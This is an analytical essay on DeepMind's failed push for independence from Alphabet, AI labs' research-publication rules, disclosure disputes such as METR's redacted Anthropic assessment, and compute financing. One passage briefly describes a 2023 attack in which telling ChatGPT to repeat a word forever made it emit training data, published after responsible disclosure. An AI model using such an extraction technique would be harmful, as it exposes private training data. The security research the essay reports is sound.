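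In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders presented their staff with a two-part plan for the lab's independence. This was a gamble, since Alphabet had not signed anything binding. The announcement put some pressure on Alphabet, which risked disappointing several hundred researchers whom its competitors would gladly have hired. But it also committed Hassabis, in front of his employees, to an outcome he could not deliver without Alphabet's agreement.

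DeepMind and Google got as far as a term sheet in 2018. A term sheet outlines a deal before lawyers write the contracts, and most of its terms are usually not binding. This one would have given DeepMind $15 billion over ten years, an average of $1.5 billion a year, which was about 50% more than Google was then spending on the lab. That must have looked like ample money for a research lab in 2018, though it would not buy much at today's prices.

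Alphabet never turned the term sheet into a contract. Page, the plan's most powerful supporter, was withdrawing from the business, and in December 2019 he handed the running of Alphabet to Pichai. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin still controlled a majority of the shareholders' votes and could in principle have insisted on the plan. According to the LessWrong review, Google's founders understood AI's future better than Pichai did but were not active enough to counter his shorter-term focus.

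Hassabis told staff on a video call in late April 2021 that the effort was over. He added that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The board was Google's existing Advanced Technology Review Council, although the founders had bargained for independent overseers in 2014. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 21 May, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* quotes its report at length.

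A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored "different structures within the Alphabet group" and still had operational autonomy (*DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, 2021). The statement did not mention that the founders had considered leaving the group with $5 billion in outside funding.

### Google's case

Google's reasons for refusing amount to this argument:

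1. AI is becoming central to Google's products, so DeepMind is no longer a side venture like Alphabet's more experimental companies.
2. A company should not hand over control of something its main products depend on.
3. Google bought DeepMind and paid for years of losses when few others would, and it is entitled to the return.
4. An independent board or a non-profit structure could deny Google both the control and the return.

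Therefore DeepMind should remain under Google's control.

The first premise was mostly a forecast when the talks began. DeepMind had helped Google save electricity in its data centres and battery life on Android phones, but The Verge judged the financial benefit unclear even in 2021, and DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019. Alphabet still reported the lab as a side venture in its accounts. Pichai's forecast turned out to be right, because within two years of the end of the talks, Google badly needed DeepMind's researchers to respond to ChatGPT.

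The second premise leaves out contracts. Google could have let DeepMind go and kept a long-term licence to everything it made, much as Microsoft later did with OpenAI's models. This would have been a real alternative, but worse for Google than ownership, because a licence covers technology that exists and gives the holder little say in what the lab works on next. Licences also end or change, as Microsoft's did.

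Google reportedly told DeepMind that a non-profit structure made no sense after all the money Google had spent. Taken literally, this is a poor argument, because the money was gone whether DeepMind left or stayed. But Google could fairly say that it had taken a large risk in the hope of a large reward, and that the founders were proposing to cancel the reward just as it began to look achievable. Alphabet's directors would have struggled to explain such a gift to shareholders. A partial spin-off would have met this objection much better than a non-profit, since Alphabet could have kept a stake.

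Google's case is good if Google should have done what was best for its owners, but it does not address the founders' claim that the owners' interests were the wrong basis for judging the decision.

### DeepMind's case

The founders' argument ran roughly as follows:

1. AGI, if anyone builds it, will affect everybody and give great power to whoever controls it.
2. The directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders, and will tend to put the shareholders' interests first.
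3. A parent that can appoint, ignore or abolish a lab's overseers can escape their control when it matters most.
4. A separate legal structure with independent directors would give more weight to everyone else.

Therefore no single company should control a lab that might build AGI.

The first premise seemed extravagant in 2015 and seems much less so now. DeepMind's history supports the third. Google agreed to an independent board in 2014, when it was competing to buy the lab, and replaced that plan with a committee of executives once the founders had no way left to object. DeepMind had also tried an outside review panel for its health work, which had no more lasting effect.

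The fourth premise is the weak point. Six of the nine seats on the proposed board would have gone to the two parties with the most to gain from the lab's success, and the public would have had no way to remove the other three directors. Independent directors can also have full legal authority and still be forced to back down, as OpenAI's were in 2023 when they dismissed Altman and then took him back within days under pressure from investors and staff. DeepMind's board would have faced a similar problem if Alphabet had been paying $1.5 billion a year, because a funder of that size can get much of what it wants by hinting that it might stop paying.

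The founders had a personal interest in independence too, because they wanted more freedom for themselves as well as a say for humanity. Their proposed structure would have secured their freedom more reliably than humanity's say. Their self-interest doesn't make their argument wrong, but it does mean that an independent DeepMind would have needed checks on its own leaders as well as on Alphabet, and the board they designed was much better at checking Alphabet.

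### Hassabis's verdict

Hassabis later came to think that the talks had been futile and that he could do more good by influencing Google from inside. Google's merger of its two AI groups in 2023 gave this view some support, because it put him in charge of building all the company's most advanced models. As head of a spin-off, he would have had no authority over Google's other researchers, who would probably have gone on building models without him.

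Hassabis found the role harder to accept than the verdict suggests. *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger*, in The Decoder, relays a report in The Information that he considered leaving Google before the merger and afterwards resented the pressure to turn research into products. The report also credits him with reorganising parts of the lab to give pure research more room, which is some evidence that influence from inside can be effective.

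The record on the military condition is worse. In 2018 Google publicly promised not to develop AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it dropped the promise. Hassabis co-wrote the blog post that presented the new principles. He may have changed his mind about what democracies need, as the post suggested, or he may have had little choice. Either way, the ban that the founders had demanded as a condition of sale now depended on what Google's leadership thought best.

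This kind of influence also lasts only as long as the person who has it. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped being Google DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman. Several engineers told Fortune they feared that the old barrier between the lab and its parent was breaking down (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy under the new structure. A board with legal powers would at least have given the engineers a firmer guarantee than Google's word.

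Hassabis's opinion deserves weight because he knows more about the talks than almost anyone, but he is judging a choice he has lived with for years, and he never got to try the alternative. The failure of the talks is good evidence that a wholly owned lab cannot negotiate its independence once its parent has decided that it needs the lab. It provides little evidence about how an independent DeepMind would have fared, because Google refused on the basis of the lab's value to Google.

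The timing probably mattered more than the legal design. Alphabet was most willing to let DeepMind go when the lab looked expensive and of little practical use, and each later success made it harder to leave. The founders could offer Alphabet little in exchange for its consent, and carrying out their threat to leave would have meant abandoning most of what they had built. Alphabet also faced no government demand to give up DeepMind, unlike AT&T, which gave up its local telephone companies because the government had sued it.

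## Publication: why companies allow it and why they restrict it

The end of the talks in 2021 left Google with the final say over what DeepMind's researchers could publish. Google was generous at first, and that July DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold, which more than two million researchers in 190 countries have used, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding some papers back for six months and stopping others altogether.

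Separating DeepMind from Google should make it more open if Google's ownership explains the change. If competition explains it, a separated DeepMind might publish even less, because its models would be almost its only source of income.

### What a company gains and loses by publishing

Companies have selfish reasons to publish research. Publishing attracts researchers, who build careers on papers, and persuades customers and governments that the company is competent. Outsiders find mistakes and make improvements that the company can use for free. Publishing can also raise demand for the company's other products. Google, for example, rents out computing, so it earns a little whenever somebody uses its machines to build on a Google paper.

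The cost is the part of a technical lead that rivals can copy, which may be much less than the value of the discovery. Rivals might have found the method themselves before long, or heard about it from someone who changed jobs. They also need time to turn a paper into a working model. Publishing pays when

*B* > *V* × *M*

where *B* is the total benefit to the company, *V* is what it earns each month from being the only one with the method, and *M* is the number of months of exclusive use it gives up. To find *M*, let *T* be the months rivals would need to find the method unaided, *d* the length of any embargo, and *a* the months they need to put a published method to use. Then *M* = *T* − *d* − *a*, or zero if that comes out negative.

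Suppose a lab finds a cheaper way to train models. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Publishing at once is worth $50 million to the lab, but publishing after six months is worth $30 million, since another group may publish the method first and take the credit. Rivals need three months to start using a published method.

| Invented case | *V* per month | *T* in months | Net result of publishing now | Net result after six months | Best choice |
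|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | $20m | 9 | 50 − 120 = −$70m | 30 − 0 = +$30m | Embargo |
| Distant rivals | $20m | 36 | 50 − 660 = −$610m | 30 − 540 = −$510m | Secrecy |
| No product yet | $1m | 36 | 50 − 33 = +$17m | 30 − 27 = +$3m | Publish now |

If rivals are nine months behind, a lab that publishes a method three months after developing it gives it to them six months early. A six-month embargo avoids this, because by then the rivals would have had the method anyway. If rivals are three years behind, the same embargo protects only a small part of the lead. Protecting all of it would take 33 months, and by then few people would want the paper. A six-month embargo is therefore sensible only in an industry whose leaders are months apart. Academics, who might never have found the method on their own, get it half a year late.

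In the formula, *B* includes only the company's own benefits, so withholding a paper can be in the company's interest even when publishing it would do far more good for others than harm to the company. Arrow made the same criticism of private research in general. Each lab would also like to read its rivals' papers while withholding its own. If they all do that, they keep their leads but lose a supply of free ideas. They may well end up worse off than when everyone published, and no single lab can fix this by publishing its own work.

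### The Transformer paper

In June 2017 eight Google researchers released *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer. Most translation programs of the time read a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary. A Transformer compares every word with every other word and learns how much weight to give each pair. It doesn't have to finish one word before starting the next, so many processors can work on a whole passage at once. The team's largest model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips and beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German by more than two points on a standard 100-point scale. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model a year later.

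Publishing was a reasonable decision given what Google knew. Better translation had some commercial value in 2017, but nobody was making serious money from language models, so Google was in the bottom row of the table. It went on to use Transformers in its own search engine and translation service. It also patented the design, though it has not used the patent to stop competitors.

It is harder to say how much Google lost by publishing the paper. A group in Montreal had introduced the underlying idea of attention in 2014, so somebody else might have reached a similar design within a year or two. Google also had at least as good a chance as OpenAI to build ChatGPT. It had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but chose not to offer it to the public. Sherwood News observes that Google was late to capitalise on its own breakthrough, and much of the loss seems due to hesitation.

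Everyone outside Google gained enormously from the Transformer paper. A rule strict enough to stop its publication would have protected Google with little downside for the company, but the rest of the world would have lost a great deal. Such a rule may now exist. Márquez reports in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that a DeepMind researcher could not imagine the lab releasing the paper today.

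### The rules the Financial Times described

The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They complained of stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said that authors often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, management could hold back papers on generative AI that DeepMind considered strategic for up to six months. Some papers never came out because they gave away sensitive information about Gemini or compared it unfavourably with a competitor's model.

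One of the cases is disputed. Staff said that DeepMind had blocked a paper about a weakness in ChatGPT because releasing it might look hostile. A person close to the lab told the Financial Times that DeepMind does not block papers on security flaws and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem. At least one earlier paper was handled this way. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind and several universities found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a word forever, would eventually output text from its training data. They warned OpenAI and published ninety days later.

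DeepMind officially replied that it still shares a great deal of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, after which teams working on Gemini products had more access to resources than research teams.

The embargo is easy to defend as a business decision, for the reasons in the table. Suppressing a result because it makes Gemini look bad is much harder to defend, because rivals can't copy anything from such a paper. Withholding it protects Google's brand but leaves people choosing between models worse informed.

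The Next Web also interviewed Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai. She found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. She was probably overstating their effect, because the embargo covered generative AI and Google was not competing over protein structures.

### Nicholas Carlini leaves

Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers behind the ChatGPT paper, left DeepMind a few weeks before the Financial Times report. He looks for security flaws in AI models and had joined Google Brain in 2018. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his colleagues and immediate managers. He wrote that he had managed to publish only through his willingness "to just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say," though to outsiders he seemed to be publishing without trouble.

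So the ChatGPT paper is weaker evidence for DeepMind's defence than it looks. A lab can have a record of publishing awkward results because a few senior people persist, while a junior researcher with the same result may never try to publish it.

Carlini believed that research on security flaws should be open by default, because no organisation will learn how to make these systems safe on its own. He also wanted scientific papers to be free of publicity and lawyers' hedging. He wrote that approval to publish had become considerably harder to get because DeepMind's leadership did not share these beliefs. He kept the details of his complaints private, so outsiders cannot judge how reasonable DeepMind was in any particular case.

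Carlini considered founding a non-profit and, briefly, a university post, but went to Anthropic, partly to influence powerful models before their release. As he understood it, Anthropic kept its work on products and on training better models to itself but published safety research because it believed safety should not be a competitive advantage. He expected more freedom there than at the corporate lab he had left, but he credited Anthropic's people and procedures for this, so his move to a stand-alone lab is weaker evidence for separation than it first appears. He admitted that he had received special assurances, and he did not trust the company completely.

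### An institute and a gag clause

A year and a half later, in August, Fortune (2026) reported that an analyst of the AI job market had linked the embargo to DeepMind's loss of researchers. In the following months, DeepMind made it easier to publish one type of writing, while a dispute grew over what its staff could say.

In September Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is the institute's managing editor and leads it with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes a forum where Google's researchers and outsiders can discuss how AGI will affect society. The first publications covered economic policy, global access, human flourishing and the transparency of models' reasoning. The institute's founders wrote that contributors "will not always agree".

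That is welcome, but essays on economic policy do not reduce Google's technical lead. All three of the institute's leaders also work for Google or its parent, so it will be more impressive when the institute publishes something that Google did not want published.

In November some of DeepMind's London staff objected to a clause in their contracts that forbids them from disparaging the company. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, called it a legally binding censorship regime. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the original Washington Post story, reports that most of the London staff signed the clause when they were hired, and that dozens joined an internal group to discuss it. It is unclear whether Google could enforce the clause, but employees who fear a lawsuit may keep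 quiet anyway. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has removed it from new contracts. The protesters want the old contracts changed too.

### Is the parent company to blame?

The claim that corporate ownership causes secrecy rests on an argument like this:

1. A parent company sells products that compete with other companies' AI.
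2. Research that its lab publishes helps those competitors.
3. The parent controls the lab's publication policy and will use it to protect its products.

Therefore a lab without a parent would publish more.

The conclusion does not follow, because a stand-alone lab also sells products and its managers control its publication policy just as firmly. The argument must also assume that a parent has more to lose from publication than a stand-alone lab does. The opposite may be true for Google, which would still have search advertising if a rival copied Gemini, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would be in serious trouble if others could copy their models.

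*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, provides a rough test. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering one piece of information about the company's main model, such as where its training data came from, how much compute it took or how people use it. Companies earned a point for each piece of information they disclosed adequately, and the average score was 41.

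| Lab | Position in 2025 | Score | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stand-alone | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Corporate lab | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Corporate lab | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | Stand-alone | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | Funded by a hedge fund with the same founder | 32 | New |
| Meta | Corporate lab | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Stand-alone | 18 | −37 |
| xAI | Stand-alone | 14 | New |

Ownership predicts very little here. Google scored between Anthropic and OpenAI. Across all 13 companies, the five large corporations with other businesses averaged 46 and the remaining eight averaged 37, but without IBM, which scored 95, the corporate average falls to 34.

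A company's customers seem to matter more. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models. A bank is more likely than someone asking a chatbot for a recipe to insist on knowing where the training data came from.

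The fall in the average score from 58 in 2024 overstates the decline in transparency, because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators in 2025 and added companies that scored badly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that Google, OpenAI and Meta wrote reports for the index, while Anthropic and DeepSeek left the researchers to compile theirs, which may have lowered those two companies' scores. The index measures how well a company documents a model, so a lab can score badly and still publish excellent papers.

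The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with open weights and a paper explaining how it had used trial and error to train the model to reason. A later version of the paper in *Nature* put the cost of that training stage at just $294,000. Other labs could copy a good deal from this, but DeepSeek still scored only 32, largely because it disclosed little about its data.

Individual companies' histories are better evidence than a single year's ranking because they show what happens when the owner stays the same. Meta owned FAIR while FAIR published freely, and still owned its AI labs when it released Llama 4 without a technical report. Google had owned DeepMind for nine years before the publication rules tightened. At both companies, the change came after language models had become valuable, which the formula represents as a rise in *V*.

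OpenAI was the first to restrict publication, although it had no parent company and a non-profit board controlled it at the time. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to give the model's size, design, training data or compute, citing competition as well as safety. A charitable mission and the absence of a parent company were therefore not enough to keep OpenAI publishing these details.

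The clearest case of openness is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which the index did not score. Ai2 releases the weights of its OLMo models along with the training data, the code and snapshots saved during training. It is a non-profit that does not compete at the frontier, so it has no lead to protect and no investors expecting one. This suggests that freedom from market pressure promotes openness more than not having a parent company does.

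Labs seem prone to suppressing embarrassing results even when they have no large parent company with a famous brand to protect. Wired reported in December 2025 that researchers had left OpenAI believing it had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms, which OpenAI disputed. Until 2024, OpenAI also had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and threatened to take back their shares if they refused.

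On this evidence, separation alone would not make DeepMind more open. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, concludes from the index that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. A new owner or board might choose differently, but it would face the same competition.

### Some research is easier to give away

A lab can be open about one kind of work and secretive about another, and the formula predicts which kind it will keep secret. Labs guard new training methods most closely because rivals can use them directly. Stanford HAI (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems. Google is the parent of a corporate lab, while OpenAI and Anthropic are stand-alone labs, but all three withhold much the same information.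 The Information (2026) reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was trying to persuade academics to publish more openly because frontier companies were publishing less.

Rivals learn something from the documentation of a finished model, but customers, regulators and researchers learn more. A model card, for example, sets out what a model can do, how the company tested it and what risks it found. Companies neglect this documentation largely because it takes time and may be embarrassing. Stanford University (2025) noted that Google was so late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments. A law could require this documentation whoever owns the lab. Wan and colleagues do not expect the market to improve disclosure on several of the most opaque subjects, and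 suggest that governments consider intervening.

Companies lose less by sharing safety research. If a rival copies a technique for stopping a model from helping criminals, the lab that published it loses little and may gain, since a scandal at one company damages them all. But some safety research also improves the product, such as a method for making a model follow instructions reliably, so someone at the company has to decide whether to treat such a paper as safety or product research.

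Scientific discoveries are often a lab's best advertisement. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, found by its AI, that an important theory of the forces inside atoms is mathematically well defined. Mathematicians can check every line of the proof without knowing anything about the model that found it, so OpenAI gains prestige without giving rivals anything they can use to train a model. But outsiders cannot tell how many failed attempts the proof took or how to repeat the feat on another problem, so much of what would be useful to other scientists stays inside the company.

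Companies treat a discovery differently when the parent can sell it. When DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, it withheld the code, and more than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, had an obvious commercial use for the system. DeepMind released the code six months later for non-commercial use. Alphabet's drug-discovery business probably did cause the secrecy in this case, and DeepMind would have had less reason to withhold the code without it. Abildgaard's worry was better founded than the embargo's wording suggests.

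### The safety case for secrecy

So far secrecy has looked like a private gain at public expense. Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI think that it can be a public service. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who posts as So8res, praised DeepMind after GPT-4's release for what he took to be a deliberate effort to avoid hype and to keep some research private. He thought that drawing attention and investment to powerful AI would feed a race that he expected to kill everyone. In premises:

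1. Publishing a better way to build powerful models helps every lab build them sooner.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make very powerful models safe, and finding out takes time.
3. A lab can keep its methods to itself and still share what it learns about safety.

Therefore labs should not publish methods that make models more powerful.

Soares regretted that DeepMind had published its Chinchilla paper in 2022. Any competitor that read it could improve its next model. DeepMind had found that labs were building their models too large and training them on too little text, and that a better ratio was about twenty tokens, the fragments of text a model learns from, per parameter. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, which took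 about 5 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³. For nearly the same compute, the smaller model was better at almost everything.

The argument is strongest for a finding like that, which is simple to copy and has little to do with safety. It is weaker as a defence of what DeepMind does now. In the invented close race above, a six-month embargo delays rivals by six months, but this makes the world safer only if somebody uses the time to work on safety. If the leading lab uses it to extend its lead, the race continues. Secrecy also makes a lead more valuable, which gives investors a reason to fund one.

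Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a lab is keeping a method secret for profit or for safety, because the lab behaves the same way in both cases. OpenAI gave both reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, and nobody outside the company could tell how much each had mattered. The two motives lead to different behavior only when secrecy would hurt the business or when the public needs the information to judge the danger.

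### METR's redacted evidence

A case of the second kind arose in November 2026. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had been trying to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, governments and the public may have little time to react. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the question. It examined data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

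The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times if one includes models from other labs.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and used it to withhold from readers a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that the cuts had happened. For a smaller review of another Anthropic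 report in the spring, METR (2026) had received five passages that the public version left out.

Anthropic's reason is exactly the one Soares would want a lab to have, but a company that cared only about its competitors would give the same one. Both motives could be sincere. Either way, the public clearly loses information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up at all. The unreleased models showed that this view was wrong. Anthropic had also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears directly on how much faster progress could get.

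An arguably accurate but selective disclosure had already given readers the wrong impression. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of the time were low but said Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold.

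Anthropic did give METR access and allowed it to publish a conclusion that was uncomfortable for the company. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for this and preferred a redacted report to none. But the public now has to trust METR on a very important claim, and METR could see only what Anthropic chose to show it.

Outsiders need to check a lab's claims, but rivals should not get its methods. Publication reveals the same information to both groups, while confidential inspection can keep it from rivals. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to subpoena the full report. An inspector with a legal right to the evidence and a duty to keep it secret could examine Google's lab on the same terms as Anthropic's, without a change in either lab's ownership.

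## Compute: who pays for it and who decides how it is used

An inspector could examine a lab under any owner, but a change of owner also changes who pays for the chips. If DeepMind left Alphabet, investors or customers would have to take over its computing bill. That is the strongest argument for keeping the lab where it is:

1. Research on frontier models needs compute on a scale that few organisations can fund.
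2. A profitable parent can supply that compute steadily, and more cheaply than the lab could buy it.
3. A separated lab would have to replace the parent's money by selling products or shares, and would lose to customers and investors the freedom it had won from its parent.

Therefore a lab that wants to stay at the frontier should stay inside its parent.

### What the leading labs spend

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 77% more than in the previous quarter. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes this figure from the company's amended securities filing and calculates that compute used up 58% of revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has signed contracts to spend about $895.4 billion over the next two decades,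 nearly all of it on compute. Microsoft will get at least $44.9 billion of this, Amazon $110 billion and Google $121.3 billion, even if Anthropic doesn't use their machines.

Alphabet's capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and servers, was $51.4 billion in the same three months, more than double the figure a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, noted that the company would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December to meet its plan, which implies about $200 billion for the year. Anthropic mostly rents its computing power, while Alphabet buys equipment that will last for years and also runs Search, YouTube and its cloud business.

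Nobody outside Alphabet can tell how much of the total goes to Google DeepMind. In its second-quarter report, Alphabet (2026) divides most costs among its lines of business but lists "certain AI-focused shared research and development activities" separately, under Alphabet-level activities. This category includes the pay and computing costs of developing general AI models, along with the company's philanthropy and some of its fines.

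OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. Annual revenue, measured at the year-end rate, had grown from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. A month later CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030.

Few organisations can pay for frontier models, but much of what DeepMind is famous for cost far less. The final version of AlphaFold 2 took about eleven days to train on 128 cores of Google's chips. The earlier experiments used much more computing power, but a lab that did only this kind of science could run on a budget far too small to build a rival to Gemini.

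### How long DeepMind's money would have lasted

DeepMind's founders had $5 billion in pledges to fund a walk-out, and the 2018 term sheet would have given them $1.5 billion a year. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was $9.86 billion, or about $107 million a day. The table shows how long each sum would pay for Anthropic's compute, or for the compute of a lab that needed half or a tenth as much.

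| Compute used | Cost per day | $5 billion lasts | $1.5 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as Anthropic | $107 million | 47 days | 14 days |
| Half as much | $54 million | 93 days | 28 days |
| A tenth as much | $11 million | 15 months | 140 days |

The top row is too pessimistic for a pure research lab, because Anthropic's bill includes the cost of answering customers' questions, which the customers pay for. But the table leaves out salaries. A lab with a tenth of Anthropic's compute and $1.5 billion a year would spend its annual budget by 20 May.

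The founders' plan might still have worked. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, was $1 billion, a fifth of what DeepMind's backers had pledged, and OpenAI used that money to reach the frontier. The pledges would have been plenty to start with, but DeepMind would have had to raise money again later. The term sheet had the same weakness, since it fixed a sum for ten years when the industry's costs were about to multiply.

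### How steady a parent's money is

Alphabet no longer pays for its data centres entirely out of what it earns, although Google's advertising looks like the modern equivalent of the regulated telephone charges that funded Bell Labs. In the third quarter its businesses brought in $42.3 billion of cash, $9.1 billion less than its capital expenditure. It was the second shortfall in a row. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. In June it had already raised $49.5 billion by selling ordinary and preferred shares, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, and named AI infrastructure among the uses.

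Arrow compared a large corporation to an insurance company because each of its projects was small compared with its revenue. Alphabet's capital expenditure now equals 40% of its revenue, and most of that spending depends on demand for AI. If that demand is lower than expected, Alphabet may have to cut research at the same time as everyone else.

Alphabet is still a much safer payer than Anthropic. Its latest filing shows $1.08 trillion of commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), a little over two years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's commitments come to about thirteen years of revenue. That comparison is harsh on Anthropic, whose revenue was twelve times what it had been a year before. Anthropic can also get out of some contracts, including its agreements with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early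 2027 (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). But Alphabet could stop building and live on advertising, while Anthropic has no comparable business to fall back on.

### Google's own chips

Most AI companies depend heavily on Nvidia chips, but Google has used its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs), since 2015. Training a model consists largely of multiplying huge grids of numbers. An ordinary processor repeatedly reads numbers from memory and writes results back, which takes time and electricity. A TPU has a grid of small multipliers that pass their results directly from one to the next, so the chip accesses memory much less often.

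Google saves money by designing its own chips. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia spent about $25 to supply every $100 of products it sold, and its customers paid the difference. Google still pays the factory that makes its chips and Broadcom, which helps design them, but it avoids the largest markup.

An outside customer can rent TPUs through Google Cloud or, more recently, buy whole TPU systems, and pays Google's markup either way. S&P Global (2026) put Google Cloud's operating margin at 32.9% in the first quarter of 2026. At that margin, compute that costs Google $1 billion to provide would cost an outsider about $1.5 billion. This estimate is rough, since the margin also reflects sales of office software and the largest customers negotiate discounts.

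An outside lab also has to predict its compute needs years ahead. Anthropic underestimated its needs for the third quarter of 2026 and spent $5 billion on compute at short notice, about half of its total compute bill. It told investors that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts, and gave the extra expense as a main reason for the quarter's operating loss of $567 million. If it had overestimated, it would still have owed the minimum payments. A lab inside Google can get more chips when an experiment goes well without signing a contract, provided that Google has the chips and is willing to give them up.

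### Raising the money without a parent

Anthropic has had little trouble finding investors. It held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). CBS News reported that its share sale in November broke the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June. The price of $83 a share, which was above the planned range (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anyone who argued in 2018 that only a company like Google could pay for frontier research was wrong.

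Later evidence gives more support to the worry about lost freedom. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice, while the company's own bills are fixed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, quotes the company's conclusion: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". A research director at such a company can fund a project with no obvious product only while sales keep rising. Price cuts and discounts had already reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

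Some of the money comes from the companies that sell Anthropic its compute. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and may provide up to $20 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets. Amazon offers up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. These terms reward Anthropic for selling more and for renting more machines. They give Google and Amazon a hold over Anthropic similar to the shipping company's hold over Alder, except that Google and Amazon have no seats on the board.

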